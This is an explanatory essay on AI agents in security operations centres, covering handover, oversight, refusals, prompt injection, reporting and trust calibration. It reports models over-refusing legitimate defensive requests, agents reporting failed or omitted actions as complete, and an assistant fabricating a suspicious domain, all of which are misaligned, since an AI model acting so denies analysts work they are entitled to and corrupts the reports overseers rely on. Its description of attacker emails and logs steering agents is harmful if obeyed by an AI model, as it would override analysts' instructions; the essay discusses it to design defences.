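An analyst who takes over a task from the agent, such as the backup server when the day shift starts at 06:00, needs to know which blocks are in place, which actions the agent started but didn't finish, and which questions are still open. The analyst and the agent must also both know who is in charge of the case. Otherwise the analyst may reconnect a laptop that the agent isolated, and the agent may isolate it again.

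Human teams already find this difficult. Maymí and Thomson cite research which found that communication between levels of security analysts was inefficient and flowed mostly upwards. Other research found that groups tend to discuss what most members already know and leave out what only one of them knows. An agent can miss information in the same way if the only engineer who knows about the update doesn't think to mention it. Maymí and Thomson also point out that fewer than ten of the 1,060 kinds of knowledge and skill in a US framework for the security workforce concerned teamwork or working with AI.

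Their paper argues for better interfaces but doesn't test one. Maymí worked for Soar Technology, which builds agents from explicit rules and goals, and the paper argues that people can correct such agents more easily than neural networks. Language models have weakened that argument, since an analyst can now correct a neural network in plain English, though she can't be sure the correction will work.

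Publications in 2019 were still mostly about future possibilities. Gomez, Mancuso and Staheli (2019) considered how to integrate agents more tightly with analysts at three stages of developing an insight, in *Considerations for Human-Machine Teaming in Cybersecurity*. Paul, Blaha and colleagues (2019) convened a panel of experts on the subject in *Opportunities and Challenges for Human-Machine Teaming in Cybersecurity Operations*.

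By 2026 researchers were watching people use such tools at work. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) describes researchers who joined a working SOC and built language-model companions with its analysts, revising them over time. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), researchers worked as analysts while they built and deployed an assistant. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) reports interviews with 25 practitioners from different organisations, some of whom drew flowcharts of how they might use a model. This work can reveal what a designer would miss, such as facts analysts never think to write down.

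Analysts most need to be able to redirect a defender when a handover goes wrong. Maymí and Thomson warned that some systems run in closed loops that leave people no chance to intervene in real time. An analyst can correct a language-model agent between its steps, for example by telling it, "That program belongs to the update, so look at the laptop instead."

Analysts can stop a defender more reliably with a switch that suspends the agent's account than with a message that says "stop", which works only if the model complies, and only once the current step is over. However, an abrupt stop can leave a job half done, for instance with the backup server blocked and no one aware of it. The switch should therefore come with a record, kept outside the agent, of every change the agent has made and how to reverse it.

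### When the model refuses

A model may also refuse a legitimate instruction. One analyst at eSentire stopped using GPT-4 immediately after it refused a request. Developers train models to refuse requests that could help an attacker, but defenders often need to ask about the same things, such as how a piece of malware survives a restart.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from 2024 on 2,390 prompts from a US competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the prompts, counting answers that avoided useful detail as refusals. They refused 43.8% of requests to secure systems against attack and 34.3% of requests to analyse malware, but no requests to analyse logs. They also refused 30.5% of prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest.

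Stating authorisation seemed to make the models more likely to refuse. They refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned it, for example by saying that the writer was on the defending team, and 11.6% of prompts that did not. People may mention authorisation mainly when a request is sensitive, which could explain the gap. To check this, Campbell and colleagues reworded prompts to remove the authorisation, and the refusal rate on the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is fairly good evidence that the statement itself increases refusals, although a second attempt at a refused prompt can also succeed by chance.

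The most striking figure, a 50% refusal rate for prompts that contained both an attack-related word and a statement of authorisation, rests on much weaker evidence. The published percentages imply that only about ten prompts were in that group.

There is a plausible reason why such statements might backfire. Suppose 5% of requests of a certain kind come from attackers, and that 40% of attackers claim to have authorisation but only 10% of defenders bother to. The chance that someone who makes the claim is an attacker is then:

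(0.05 × 0.4) / (0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 17%

With these invented numbers, a claim of authorisation more than triples the suspicion, even though 83% of the people who make it are telling the truth. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned a similar association between claims of authorisation and attempts to trick them.

Newer models still have trouble judging such requests. In *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) tested eight of them on offensive security tasks, which differ from a SOC's usual work. Four refused nearly every task on harmless practice servers with real-looking addresses. In more realistic settings, where the right response was to refuse, six of the eight refused no more than 5% of the time. The models seemed to rely on the wording of the request and rarely inspected the target. Jones and colleagues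 recommend that agents inspect it first, but concede that an agent can't reliably verify a claim of authorisation.

A model's refusal is more dangerous when no analyst is watching. Campbell and colleagues warn that an agent could fail silently and report the job as complete. They go too far in arguing that agents can't rephrase a refused request, because developers can program an agent to try again or pass the task to a person. Before relying on a model, a SOC could test it on the SOC's past cases and have the software flag every refusal as unfinished work.

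### Vetted access

If a written claim proves nothing, a provider can check the customer instead, as OpenAI does in its Daybreak programme. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the most advanced models. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) set out two levels of access for approved users, with identity checks, monitoring and legal declarations.

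Daybreak Blue, the level OpenAI recommends for most defenders, covers work such as incident response and malware analysis. It removes the filters outside the model that screen requests. Daybreak Red is for vulnerability research and security testing, and gives access to models trained to refuse less.

In OpenAI's own test, removing the filters barely increased compliance with requests for advanced attack techniques, because the model itself was trained to refuse. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, complied 1.5% of the time with filters and 2.0% through Daybreak Blue, which removes them. The specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber complied 95.0% of the time. Triage analysts don't normally make such requests, so the 2.0% is little evidence of how useful Blue would be in a SOC. A refusal rate for everyday incident response would be more informative.

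Vetting also gives some defenders more access than others, and a small company's SOC may have to use the ordinary model. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI chose a small group of testers, including the US government and protectors of critical infrastructure, for the full cyber abilities of its GPT-6 Astra model. It also reports that OpenAI regards sales to defenders as a critical source of revenue. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) relays a TechCrunch report that some researchers think the limits on Blue put defenders at a disadvantage against attackers, who can use freely downloadable models with the safeguards removed.

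Approval establishes who the customer is, but the customer still has to tell the model which systems it may touch on a given night. OpenAI advises Daybreak users to specify the authorised systems and actions and to enforce those limits with permission settings. In November it released GPT-6 Cyber, a model trained to stay within the scope that researchers set, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*. This training should make written limits more dependable, but it can't replace the permission settings.

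### Keeping commands apart from evidence

An agent can also take instructions from the wrong person. To investigate the accountant's laptop, it has to read the email the attacker wrote to deliver the malicious document. In that email, the attacker might claim that the security team has already approved the attachment. This claim has much the same form as the analyst's true remark about the finance department's monthly macro, and the model receives both as text. Security researchers call it prompt injection when text like the attacker's steers a model as if it were an instruction. Logs can cause the same problem, because outsiders can choose some of the file names and other text that end up in them.

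The remedy is to separate commands from evidence. The software should accept instructions only through a channel where it has verified the sender. It should label everything the agent retrieves as evidence and include the source. The agent can then report the email's claim of approval without acting on it. Labels reduce the risk but don't remove it, because the model still processes the commands and the evidence together.

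Permissions enforced outside the model therefore still matter. OpenAI also recommends a mode for its coding agent that reviews actions needing elevated permissions before they run. Developers can split the work between two components. One reads the email but can't act, and passes only set fields, such as the sender and the type of attachment, to a second that can act. The second component may then miss a useful detail in the email's wording. Ndichu and colleagues recommend testing language models in SOCs for resistance to prompt injection and auditing the limits on the tools they can use.

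The agent needs the engineers' change record to recognise the update on the backup server, so a rule against believing anything in the evidence would be too strict. The analyst solves this by naming the record in the instruction and saying what to use it for. If the record also contained a request to switch off monitoring on the server, the agent should show that request to the analyst and leave the monitoring on.

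## How a defender reports to analysts

The analyst who takes over the backup server at 06:00 has only the agent's report to go on. It needs to give the conclusion, the evidence for it, anything the agent could not check, the actions it took and how to reverse them. After the night with the accountant's laptop, the report might be:

> An intruder probably controls the accountant's laptop. The agent found no evidence that the intruder got into the backup server, but some of the server's records are missing. The laptop contacted an unfamiliar address 31 times from 19:04 and tried to log in to the server at 22:51 (searches 1 and 2). The server sent no login records between 22:40 and 23:20, so the agent could not tell whether the login succeeded. The new program on the server matches the approved change record (search 3). The agent isolated the laptop at 23:02 and blocked the server's internet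 connections, except to the update supplier, at 23:03. Both measures are still in place. An analyst can reverse them by releasing the laptop in the EDR console and deleting firewall rule 212. The laptop should stay isolated until someone has removed the malware and changed the accountant's password.

A defender's report starts with the conclusion because a busy analyst may read nothing else, so the conclusion has to mention any missing records. Each piece of evidence is listed with the number of the search that produced it, so the analyst can open the result instead of repeating the search.

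The list of actions should come from the record kept outside the agent, because a language model can omit an action or report a failed one as successful. The reversal steps should include the condition for running a command as well as the command itself, since releasing the laptop too early would reconnect the intruder. An analyst can restore a firewall rule that the agent edited only if the software saved the old version first. If the agent wipes a disk, the report should make clear that nobody can undo it.

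*Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps* (Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, 2026) describes an assistant whose reports contain a verdict, the reasoning, the suspicious addresses and files, the evidence and some recommendations. The assistant can only read data, so it has no actions to list or reverse. But the format has no separate section for what the assistant failed to check, which is easy to leave out.

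### When a search finds nothing

Suppose the evidence from the laptop puts the chance that the intruder got into the backup server at 20%. Suppose also that a successful break-in leaves a trace in complete login records 90% of the time, and that harmless activity never leaves such a trace. If the agent searches complete records and finds nothing, the chance of a break-in falls to:

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 2.4%

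If the records for that period are missing, the search finds nothing whether or not the intruder got in, so the chance that they did stays at 20%. If the agent reports "no sign of attack" in both cases, the analyst can't tell them apart, even though the risk is eight times higher when the records are missing. The gap may even be a reason for suspicion, since intruders sometimes switch logging off, although the engineers' update could also have caused it.

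The agent can often detect the problem with one more search for records of any kind from the server during those 40 minutes. If a busy server has no records for that period, the log is probably missing.

Agents can also conclude too much from a search that finds nothing, even when the logs are complete. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) gave 1,247 alerts from a recording of a four-day attack to five kinds of agent, all built on GPT-4.1. The agents had to find their own evidence in a working SIEM. The attack produced 225 of the alerts, and every kind of agent dismissed at least 40.4% of those.

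In one common design, the model chooses each search after reading the previous result. It dismissed 98.6% of the attack alerts for which every search came back empty, compared with 30.3% of those for which at least one search returned something. Alerts that produce empty searches may be harder, so the empty results may not have caused the dismissals. But none of the five designs checked whether the agent had searched enough before it closed an alert.

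Across all five, 1,148 dismissals came after searches that all returned nothing, and 211 of those dismissals (18%) were wrong. Attacks are much rarer in an ordinary SOC, so the share of wrong dismissals would be far smaller there and the errors easier to overlook.

When a model reviewed its own decisions, it introduced more errors than it fixed. One kind of agent corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 right ones wrong, and another corrected 25 but made 132 wrong. An analyst should therefore give little weight to an agent's assurance that it has double-checked its work.

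Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which one agent proposes a verdict, a second challenges it and a third decides. The system can dismiss an alert only with positive evidence that the activity was harmless or after a sufficiently complete investigation. It missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the original five. The requirement for dismissal is sensible, but the researchers designed the system around failures on these same alerts. About 98% of the attack alerts also came from two kinds of web scanning, so a test on other attacks would be more convincing.

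### What an "uncertain" verdict costs

An agent that reports that it can't reach a conclusion is safer than one that guesses, but someone then has to finish the investigation. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026) measures how often this happens.

The researchers invented an alert with no detail beyond "Suspicious behaviour" and paired it with two half-hour sets of logs from the same web server, one recorded during an attack and one during a quiet period. In the simple version, a model received the alert and an overview of the network alerts and gave a verdict. In the full version, the model first chose up to four prepared searches, could write one of its own, and had to search the text logs for keywords. A second call to the model summarised the results, and a third gave the verdict or asked for one more round. The researchers ran each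 version 100 times on each set of logs with each of four models.

The simple version never identified the attack. The paper's text describes the models as calling the attack benign, but its own results show that only Gemma always did so. Claude 3 Haiku answered "uncertain" in 99% of runs, GPT-5-mini in all of them and Qwen3 in 65%. With the full version, the results were:

| Model | Attack called malicious | Attack called uncertain | Harmless logs called benign | Harmless logs called uncertain |
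|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 94% | 6% | 89% | 10% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81% | 15% | 52% | 48% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3 30B | 95% | 2% | 85% | 14% |

If these rates held for 10,000 harmless alerts, Claude 3 Haiku would return 1,000 of them to analysts as uncertain, and GPT-5-mini would return all 10,000. GPT-5-mini performed best on the attack, but in a SOC that investigated every uncertain case, analysts would still have to decide every one of these alerts, though they would start with the evidence it had collected. Eilertsen and colleagues argue that uncertainty is preferable to a wrong verdict, which is reasonable as long as the model settles enough of the other cases.

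"Uncertain" also meant different things in the two versions. In the simple version, GPT-5-mini labeled everything uncertain, so the label contained no information. In the full version, it labeled only the harmless logs uncertain, so on these logs "uncertain" effectively meant "harmless". That interpretation isn't reliable elsewhere, since Gemma labeled the attack uncertain in 15% of runs. A SOC needs to check how a model's uncertain cases turned out before deciding how urgently to treat them.

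The improvement in detection is large, but it comes from one attack and one invented alert. Repeating a run 100 times measures a model's consistency but doesn't test it on new attacks. The models also had instructions to look for repeated login failures, which were a prominent part of this attack. The simple version had no access to the detailed logs, so the comparison mainly shows that a model needs evidence. It can't separate the benefit of the structured steps from that of seeing the logs.

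### Evidence an analyst can check

Verifiability, or how easily an analyst can check a conclusion against the evidence, mattered a great deal in the fieldwork for *It is Not Yet Another Tool*. For that fieldwork, two doctoral students from the University of South Florida spent about 14 months as Tier 1 analysts in a large university's SOC. Most of their colleagues were also students, who worked 10 to 20 hours a week.

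The researchers built an agent, the Companion, around the steps they had learned on the job. It looks up a suspicious external address in reputation services, searches the SIEM for the internal computer that contacted it, and uses network records to identify the device and its owner. Then it drafts the report that the analyst would otherwise write. Its models run inside the SOC's own network and it has read-only access, so a failed investigation wastes time but doesn't alter any systems.

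In the last four months, the researchers offered the Companion to analysts whom the SOC's managers considered experienced enough, and let them choose which tickets to use it on. Six analysts used it. The researchers compared the Companion's drafts with the analysts' final reports on 108 tickets from 29 April to 31 July 2026.

At first the Companion reported its lookup results as text. The analysts wouldn't accept them even when they were correct, and one insisted on repeating every lookup by hand. In their own reports, the analysts had always attached screenshots from the security tools. On 28 May, the first ticket appeared with screenshots of the page behind each lookup. Separate software took these screenshots, so the model couldn't produce them itself, though it could still write a false sentence about a lookup.

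Analysts used the Companion on only three tickets in the four weeks before the change, and on 47.9% of the SOC's tickets in the last four weeks measured. They kept at least some of the screenshots in 90% of the reports after the change. This is decent evidence that screenshots helped, though analysts also had more time to get used to the tool, and its use varied with who was on shift.

A screenshot proves that a lookup happened and what it returned, but an analyst still has to judge whether the result is relevant. In one case, an alert included a link about a known piece of malware only as background. The Companion looked up that malware and reported it as though it were on the computer under investigation. Nothing connected the two, so even a genuine screenshot of the lookup would have been irrelevant.

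### What analysts kept and what they changed

In the study, analysts' final reports on 98 of the 108 tickets (91%) contained some or all of the text from the Companion's draft. They relied on the Companion more to gather evidence than to interpret it, keeping its verdict on only 67% of tickets and its recommendation on 69%.

On 34 tickets, the analysts replaced the Companion's recommended action with no action, often changing little else in the draft. They never added a stronger action than it had proposed. This pattern may be right in a SOC where most alerts are harmless, but nobody independently reinvestigated the tickets, so the study can't show how often the analysts or the Companion were correct.

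The Companion marked 40 tickets as uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of them as harmless. Fifteen of those 26 concerned the same kind of alert, about a service that makes a private computer reachable from the internet. Attackers use this service, but so do students for their own projects. The analysts knew that such use was ordinary at a university, but the Companion had no tool for finding this out.

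In about a quarter of all final reports, analysts deleted the Companion's stated doubts and closed the ticket as harmless. If they also leave out their reason, a later reader can't tell whether someone resolved the doubt or ignored it. If the Companion's draft named the missing fact, such as whether students commonly use the service, the analyst could find the answer, record it as the reason for her decision, and add it to the Companion's standing instructions.

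A defender should explain why it is uncertain, because the analyst's next step depends on the reason. On five tickets, the Companion and the analyst reached opposite verdicts because they disagreed about how much weight to give an address's clean reputation when its traffic matched a known attack pattern. More searching might not settle that kind of disagreement, so the report should describe the conflicting evidence and leave the analyst to weigh it. If the doubt comes from a missing log, someone has to find the records.

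The coders also found one fabrication, a suspicious web domain that was not in the alert or any search result. It looked like the other evidence in the draft, and the analyst caught the error only by asking where the domain had come from.

### How much time the Companion saved

The researchers estimate that the Companion saved its three main users 30–50% of the time they spent on a ticket. These three supplied 100 of the 108 tickets. The software recorded how long they took with the Companion, but the times without it are the analysts' own estimates:

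| Analyst | Median with the Companion | Estimated time by hand |
|---|---|---|
| A2 | 9.9 minutes | 10–20 minutes |
| A3 | 7.6 minutes | About 15 minutes, up to an hour for something new |
| A5 | 20.6 minutes | 8 minutes for routine tickets, 20–30 for complex ones |

The recorded times include interruptions, so they probably overstate the work, but analysts may have picked tickets that suited the Companion. A5's figures are consistent with a modest time saving if most of the tickets were complex, and with none if most were routine. A5 nevertheless reported saving ten minutes a ticket.

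In an earlier test by Banstola and colleagues, two researchers handled eight tickets twice, once by hand and once with the assistant, and reported that the assistant saved about 40% of the time. When they worked by hand first, the assisted attempts took 56% less time in total, but when they used the assistant first, the assisted attempts took only 4% less. In both cases, what they already knew about the ticket helped them on the second attempt.

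If that knowledge speeds up both methods by the same proportion, its effect cancels out when the two ratios are multiplied. The assisted time is then √(0.44 × 0.96) ≈ 0.65 of the time by hand, a saving of about 35%. This is within the later estimate of 30–50%, but the 35% figure is based on eight tickets and on researchers testing their own system. Neither study measured how much of the saving would remain if analysts checked every claim.

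### Whether shaping the system raises trust

Analysts could rewrite the Companion's standing instructions, including the order of its searches and the layout of its reports. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* concludes that the more analysts shaped the Companion, the more comfortable they became trusting its output. Its main evidence is a score for how much of each draft's wording remained in the final report. A report written without the draft still scores about 50%, because it mentions the same addresses and devices.

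The median score was 98.2% on the 55 tickets where the Companion ran under an analyst's own instructions, and 69.8% on the 38 tickets where it ran under the original instructions. But analysts who already liked the Companion were probably more willing to write instructions for it and to use its drafts. Three people supplied nearly all the tickets, so one or two enthusiasts could account for much of the difference.

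The score is also a poor measure of trust. An analyst who tells the Companion to lay out a report exactly as she would has less to rewrite, even if she checks the evidence as carefully as before. In July the researchers changed the layout in the shared instructions in response to feedback, but did not change the investigation. The median score on the 15 tickets under that version was 94.2%, close to the figure for personal instructions. Although the sample is small, this suggests that much of the effect of personal instructions comes from a suitable layout, whoever writes it.

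Analysts reused the draft text less often when they had made corrections during the investigation. They sent a further message on only 17 tickets, and they discarded the draft text on 24% of those, compared with 7% of the rest. This doesn't refute the claim either, since people are more likely to step in when an investigation is going badly.

*A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* describes a similar move from scepticism to regular use over six months in a company SOC. Two of its researchers also worked on the university study, so the two studies are not fully independent.

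A better test would randomly assign each ticket to the analyst's own instructions, a colleague's or the shared ones, use the same layout for all three, and include some drafts with known errors. Shaping the system has improved analysts' reliance on it if it leads them to accept more of the correct drafts but no more of the wrong ones, and has only made them less careful if they accept more of both.

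### What explanations achieve

Many researchers have tried to help analysts by explaining how a model reached its output. In *Survey Perspective*, Rastogi, Dhanuka and colleagues (2025) asked security staff what they wanted from such explanations and showed them two mock-up dashboards. Respondents valued confidence scores, links to known attackers and methods, and an account of which factors affected the result. They preferred charts to long text and wanted specific steps for dealing with an attack rather than general advice.

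The survey received 236 responses, some of them written by AI. Three graduate researchers removed those they identified, but the paper doesn't give the number that remained. Most respondents had not used explanation tools, so the survey is evidence of what people think they would like.

In *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations* (2022), Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories in the US studied how analysts used a tool that explained a classifier's scores. They added the tool to the systems of an 11-person security team at a large company, where the classifier scored files such as PDFs. The tool showed which features of a file had most affected its score.

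Suppose the average file scores 0.10 and a particular file scores 0.80. The tool's method divides the 0.70 difference among the file's features, perhaps +0.45 for an embedded script, +0.30 for an unusual structure and −0.05 for a familiar format. The tool drew the ten most influential features as bars, red for malicious and green for benign.

The researchers recorded how analysts used their systems for 36 days before the tool arrived and 43 days after. Over both periods, the classifier raised 2,834 alerts, and analysts promoted 17 for deeper investigation. They opened an older form of explanation in two of the nine cases before the tool arrived, and the new tool in two of the eight cases after.

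The paper also reports that the tool didn't improve accuracy, but its evidence is very weak. It compares analysts' decisions with the classifier's output in the four cases where someone opened an explanation. The analysts agreed with the classifier in three, and in the fourth the classifier was uncertain. This comparison doesn't measure accuracy, because an analyst who agrees with a wrong classifier is also wrong, and four cases are too few to reveal an improvement. Only one of the 11 analysts completed the questionnaire about trust.

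Analysts made little use of the tool, partly because it was in a different program from the one where they recorded their decisions, and partly because some had missed the training. More importantly, checking the classifier wasn't part of their job. They wanted to know whether the file was malicious, and they could check that by looking at the file itself. Nyre-Yu and colleagues found more interest among the people who maintained the classifier, who needed to know why it made mistakes.

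This may be why the Companion's screenshots did better. They helped analysts check a claim about the attack, whereas the bars described the inner workings of a classifier. Reviewers of financial transactions in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022) similarly wanted explanations they could easily check against other data, along with a record of how accurate past explanations had been.

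Such a record would also make confidence scores more useful. In the Oslo study, the model produced its own score by following written guidance, and a 0.9 from such a model doesn't mean it is right nine times in ten. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) compared styles of explanation with 24 participants. Analysts in that study found a confidence score alone "helpful but insufficient", especially for ambiguous or high-risk alerts.

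The participants praised counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed the verdict. Ndichu and colleagues consider these particularly suitable for SOCs because they suggest what to investigate next. For the backup server, the agent might write that it would have attributed the new program to an intruder if the file fingerprint had not matched the change record, which tells the analyst which fact to check. A language model's explanation can misdescribe its own behaviour, but a SOC can test the explanation by rerunning the case with a fingerprint that does not match.

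## How trust is matched to reliability

An analyst who rechecked everything in a defender's reports would save little time by using it, so she has to accept some of its output unchecked. Her trust is well calibrated if it matches how reliable the defender is on each task, so that she accepts the kinds of verdict that are nearly always right and checks the kinds that are often wrong. A confidence score can be calibrated in the engineers' sense described earlier even if the analysts who read it trust it far too much or too little.

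### What trust rests on

John Lee and Katrina See gave the best-known account of trust calibration in *Trust in Automation* (2004). They argued that people base their trust on three kinds of information: what the automation does, including its past record (performance); how it works and whether its method suits the situation (process); and what its designers built it to do (purpose).

In the case of the accountant's laptop, performance would be the defender's record on earlier alerts about office macros. Process would be the searches it ran and whether they could have found an intruder. Purpose matters because a verdict of "probably harmless" means something different when it comes from an agent designed never to miss an attack than when it comes from one designed to shorten the queue.

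A newly installed defender has no track record in the security operations center, so analysts have to judge it by how it works and what it is designed to do, which they know mainly from the vendor. A language model's fluent explanation of how it works can also lead analysts to trust it more than its record justifies.

Lee and See added two ideas, resolution and specificity, that explain why a single level of trust for a whole system is a poor guide. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. An analyst's trust has poor resolution if she trusts a defender that is right 60% of the time about as much as one that is right 95% of the time. Specificity is whether her trust applies to a particular function at a particular time. An analyst whose trust is highly specific might accept the defender's verdicts on phishing emails, check its verdicts on scripts,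 and check everything on a night when the server's logs are missing.

Analysts' trust in a tool can also change when its reliability doesn't. *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defenses* describes simulated SOC scenarios in which participants used an AI triage tool. Small interface details, such as the wording of explanations and how often high-confidence alerts appeared, influenced whether participants over-relied on the tool or stayed sceptical. Redesigning the screen could therefore change how analysts use an autonomous defender, even if the defender makes the same mistakes as before.

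### A day with 10,000 alerts

Imagine a SOC that receives 10,000 alerts a day, of which 10 come from real attacks. Its defender catches 95% of the attacks and correctly clears 99% of the harmless alerts. The volume is high but not absurd, since Mohsin and colleagues cite a global study in which SOC teams faced 4,484 alerts a day. On an average day the results would be:

| | Real attacks | Harmless alerts | Total |
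|---|---|---|---|
| Defender raises an alarm | 9.5 | 99.9 | 109.4 |
| Defender clears the alert | 0.5 | 9,890.1 | 9,890.6 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

The analysts get about 109 alarms, of which 9.5/109.4, or 8.7%, are real. The defender misses one attack every two days.

The defender's overall accuracy is 99.0%, slightly below the 99.9% of a program that cleared every alert. Overall accuracy also hides how much less reliable the defender's alarms are (right 8.7% of the time) than its clearances (99.995%).

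After a week, the analysts have dealt with about 700 false alarms, but they probably haven't heard about the three or four attacks the defender missed. They may well conclude that its alarms are worthless and its clearances are safe, which would lead to disuse of the alarms and over-reliance on the clearances. In the study that Mohsin and colleagues cite, overloaded teams ignored 67% of their alerts. If the analysts here ignored 67% of the defender's alarms at random, they would miss 6.4 of the 9.5 attacks it catches each day. Including the attacks the defender itself misses, the SOC would miss almost seven of the ten attacks each day.

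### Why missed attacks stay hidden

Analysts investigate alarms, so they usually find out about a false positive the same day. They have no reason to look at a cleared alert unless the SOC asks them to. Checking a random sample of cleared alerts is an obvious remedy, but it is very slow when attacks are this rare. If analysts check 100 a day, the number of missed attacks they can expect to find each day is:

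100 × 0.5/9,890.6 ≈ 0.005

That is about one every 198 days, and the defender misses 99 attacks in that time. At ten minutes a check, the analysts would spend about 3,300 hours to find one.

A long run of clean checks is also weak evidence that the defender is good. Suppose it began missing all ten attacks every day. About one cleared alert in 990 would then be an attack, and analysts who checked 3,000 of them in a month would still have about a 5% chance of finding none. They would probably notice sooner that the alarms had stopped turning up attacks.

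It helps to check the alerts where mistakes are most likely. Tsegai and colleagues found that agents often dismissed attacks when every search came back empty. If half of this defender's misses were among 500 such alerts a day, checking 100 of them daily would reveal a miss about every 20 days, ten times as often as before. The SOC should still check some other alerts at random, because it may be wrong about where the misses are.

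The absence of a known breach is no better a test. The Institute for Defense Analyses in the US warns in a framework for evaluating teams that mission outcomes alone can't identify a system's potential vulnerabilities. A month without a known breach may mean that the defender works, that nobody attacked anything important, or that an intruder is still inside.

### What an 8.7% alarm justifies

An alarm's 8.7% chance of being real is above the earlier cost threshold of 3.8% for isolating a laptop but far below the 67% threshold for shutting down a payment server. If every alarm concerned a laptop, isolating all of them would each day cost about £20,000 in needless interruptions (99.9 × £200) and prevent £47,500 in losses from waiting (9.5 × £5,000). For an alarm on the payment server, an immediate shutdown would cost £91,300 on average, compared with £4,300 for waiting for an analyst.

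Isolating the laptops therefore saves money on average, but it also cuts off about 100 innocent users every day. The calculation may not hold with that many interruptions, because the £200 cost of a wrongful isolation depends on someone reconnecting the laptop the next morning. A help desk with 100 extra calls a day could easily fall two days behind, which would raise the cost to £2,000. With these numbers, isolation stops saving money once a wrongful isolation costs more than about £475.

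The SOC can do much better by splitting the results by type of alert. The same 109 alarms might come from two sources:

| Type of alert | Real attacks | Caught | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password-stealing programs | 8 | 8 | 2 | 80% |
| Unusual scripts | 2 | 1.5 | 97.9 | 1.5% |
| Both | 10 | 9.5 | 99.9 | 8.7% |

The 8.7% chance that an alarm is real is an average across different types of alarm. The chance is well above the threshold for isolating a laptop when the alarm is about a password-stealing program, but below it when the alarm is about a script. If the defender isolates laptops only for password-stealer alarms, it cuts off two innocent users a day instead of 100 and still acts on eight of the 9.5 attacks it caught. The net benefit rises from about £27,500 a day to £39,600. Analysts can deal with the script alarms.

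The 95% catch rate was misleading too, since the defender caught every password stealer but only three quarters of the malicious scripts. This is harder for a real SOC to discover, because it can count false alarms from its closed cases but can't calculate a catch rate without knowing how many attacks the defender cleared as harmless.

### Planting attacks

A SOC can solve that problem by staging attacks itself. Testers run known attack steps on the organisation's own systems, or add recorded ones to its logs, and count how many the defender catches. If it catches 95 of 100, its true catch rate on attacks like these is probably between 89% and 98%. The test also produces five misses to study, and random checks would take about 990 days to find that many.

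The results apply only to attacks like the ones planted. Testers can plant only what they think of, and 100 versions of one script test little more than that script. They should plant every type of attack that the SOC wants to rely on the defender to catch, and report the results for each type separately. They also need to include harmless activity that looks suspicious, such as the finance department's macro, because a defender that raised an alarm about everything would catch every planted attack.

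Neither the defender nor any analysts included in the test should be able to recognise it from a giveaway such as an account named "redteam". Someone outside the shift should know about the test, however, and be able to stop a containment action that would interrupt real work.

Planting too many attacks can distort trust. If testers plant 100 in one day, about half of that day's alarms will be caused by attacks, and analysts may expect the same the following week. Planting one a day would raise the share only from 8.7% to about 9.5%, but it would take over three months to produce 100 cases. A SOC may therefore prefer to test the software alone with a large batch and plant a few attacks for the whole team.

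### Before the software may act

A defender that catches an attack may still choose the wrong response. A SOC can test its responses by letting it investigate live alerts for some weeks with its containment permissions switched off, while software records what it would have done. Analysts handle the same alerts without seeing the defender's verdicts, which they might otherwise copy. A senior analyst then settles the disagreements without knowing which verdicts came from the defender, and should also review some cases where the two agreed, because both can make the same mistake.

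The number of cases the SOC needs depends on the action. Suppose the defender proposes ten containment actions and eight turn out to be justified. With ten cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. Even 44% is far above the 3.8% needed to isolate a laptop, but it is below the 67% needed to shut down the payment server, so the SOC needs more cases for the server. If 80 of 100 proposals were justified, the range would narrow to about 71% to 87%, which is high enough for the shutdown.

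Mohsin and colleagues left open how good a record must be before a SOC raises the level of autonomy. A calculation like this gives one possible answer, and it also shows why some actions may never qualify. If a SOC sees three serious proposals a year to shut down its payment server, collecting 100 would take over 30 years, and successes with laptops can't substitute for them. Shutting down the server should therefore continue to require an analyst's approval.

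If the results are good enough, the defender can begin proposing actions for approval, and later carry out one kind of action on one kind of target. Approvals are weaker evidence than the earlier comparison, because an analyst who approves every proposal without checking it will give the defender an excellent record. The SOC should also decide in advance which results would lead it to withdraw permission, because that decision is harder once people depend on the automation.

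### After an update

A defender's record of good results applies only to the version of the software that produced it. When Eilertsen and colleagues ran four models through the same investigation steps, one classified most harmless logs as benign and another classified all of them as uncertain. A provider that replaces the model can change a defender's behaviour just as much, even if the analyst's screen looks the same.

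Reliability also depends on the software around the model. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) reports a test of four agent frameworks, the programs that run a model in a loop and give it tools. The researchers paired each framework with three Claude models and gave all 12 combinations the same new security puzzles that human teams faced in a live competition. Results varied sharply with the agent's design. A SOC should therefore retest the defender after a change to its tools, its standing instructions or the logs it searches.

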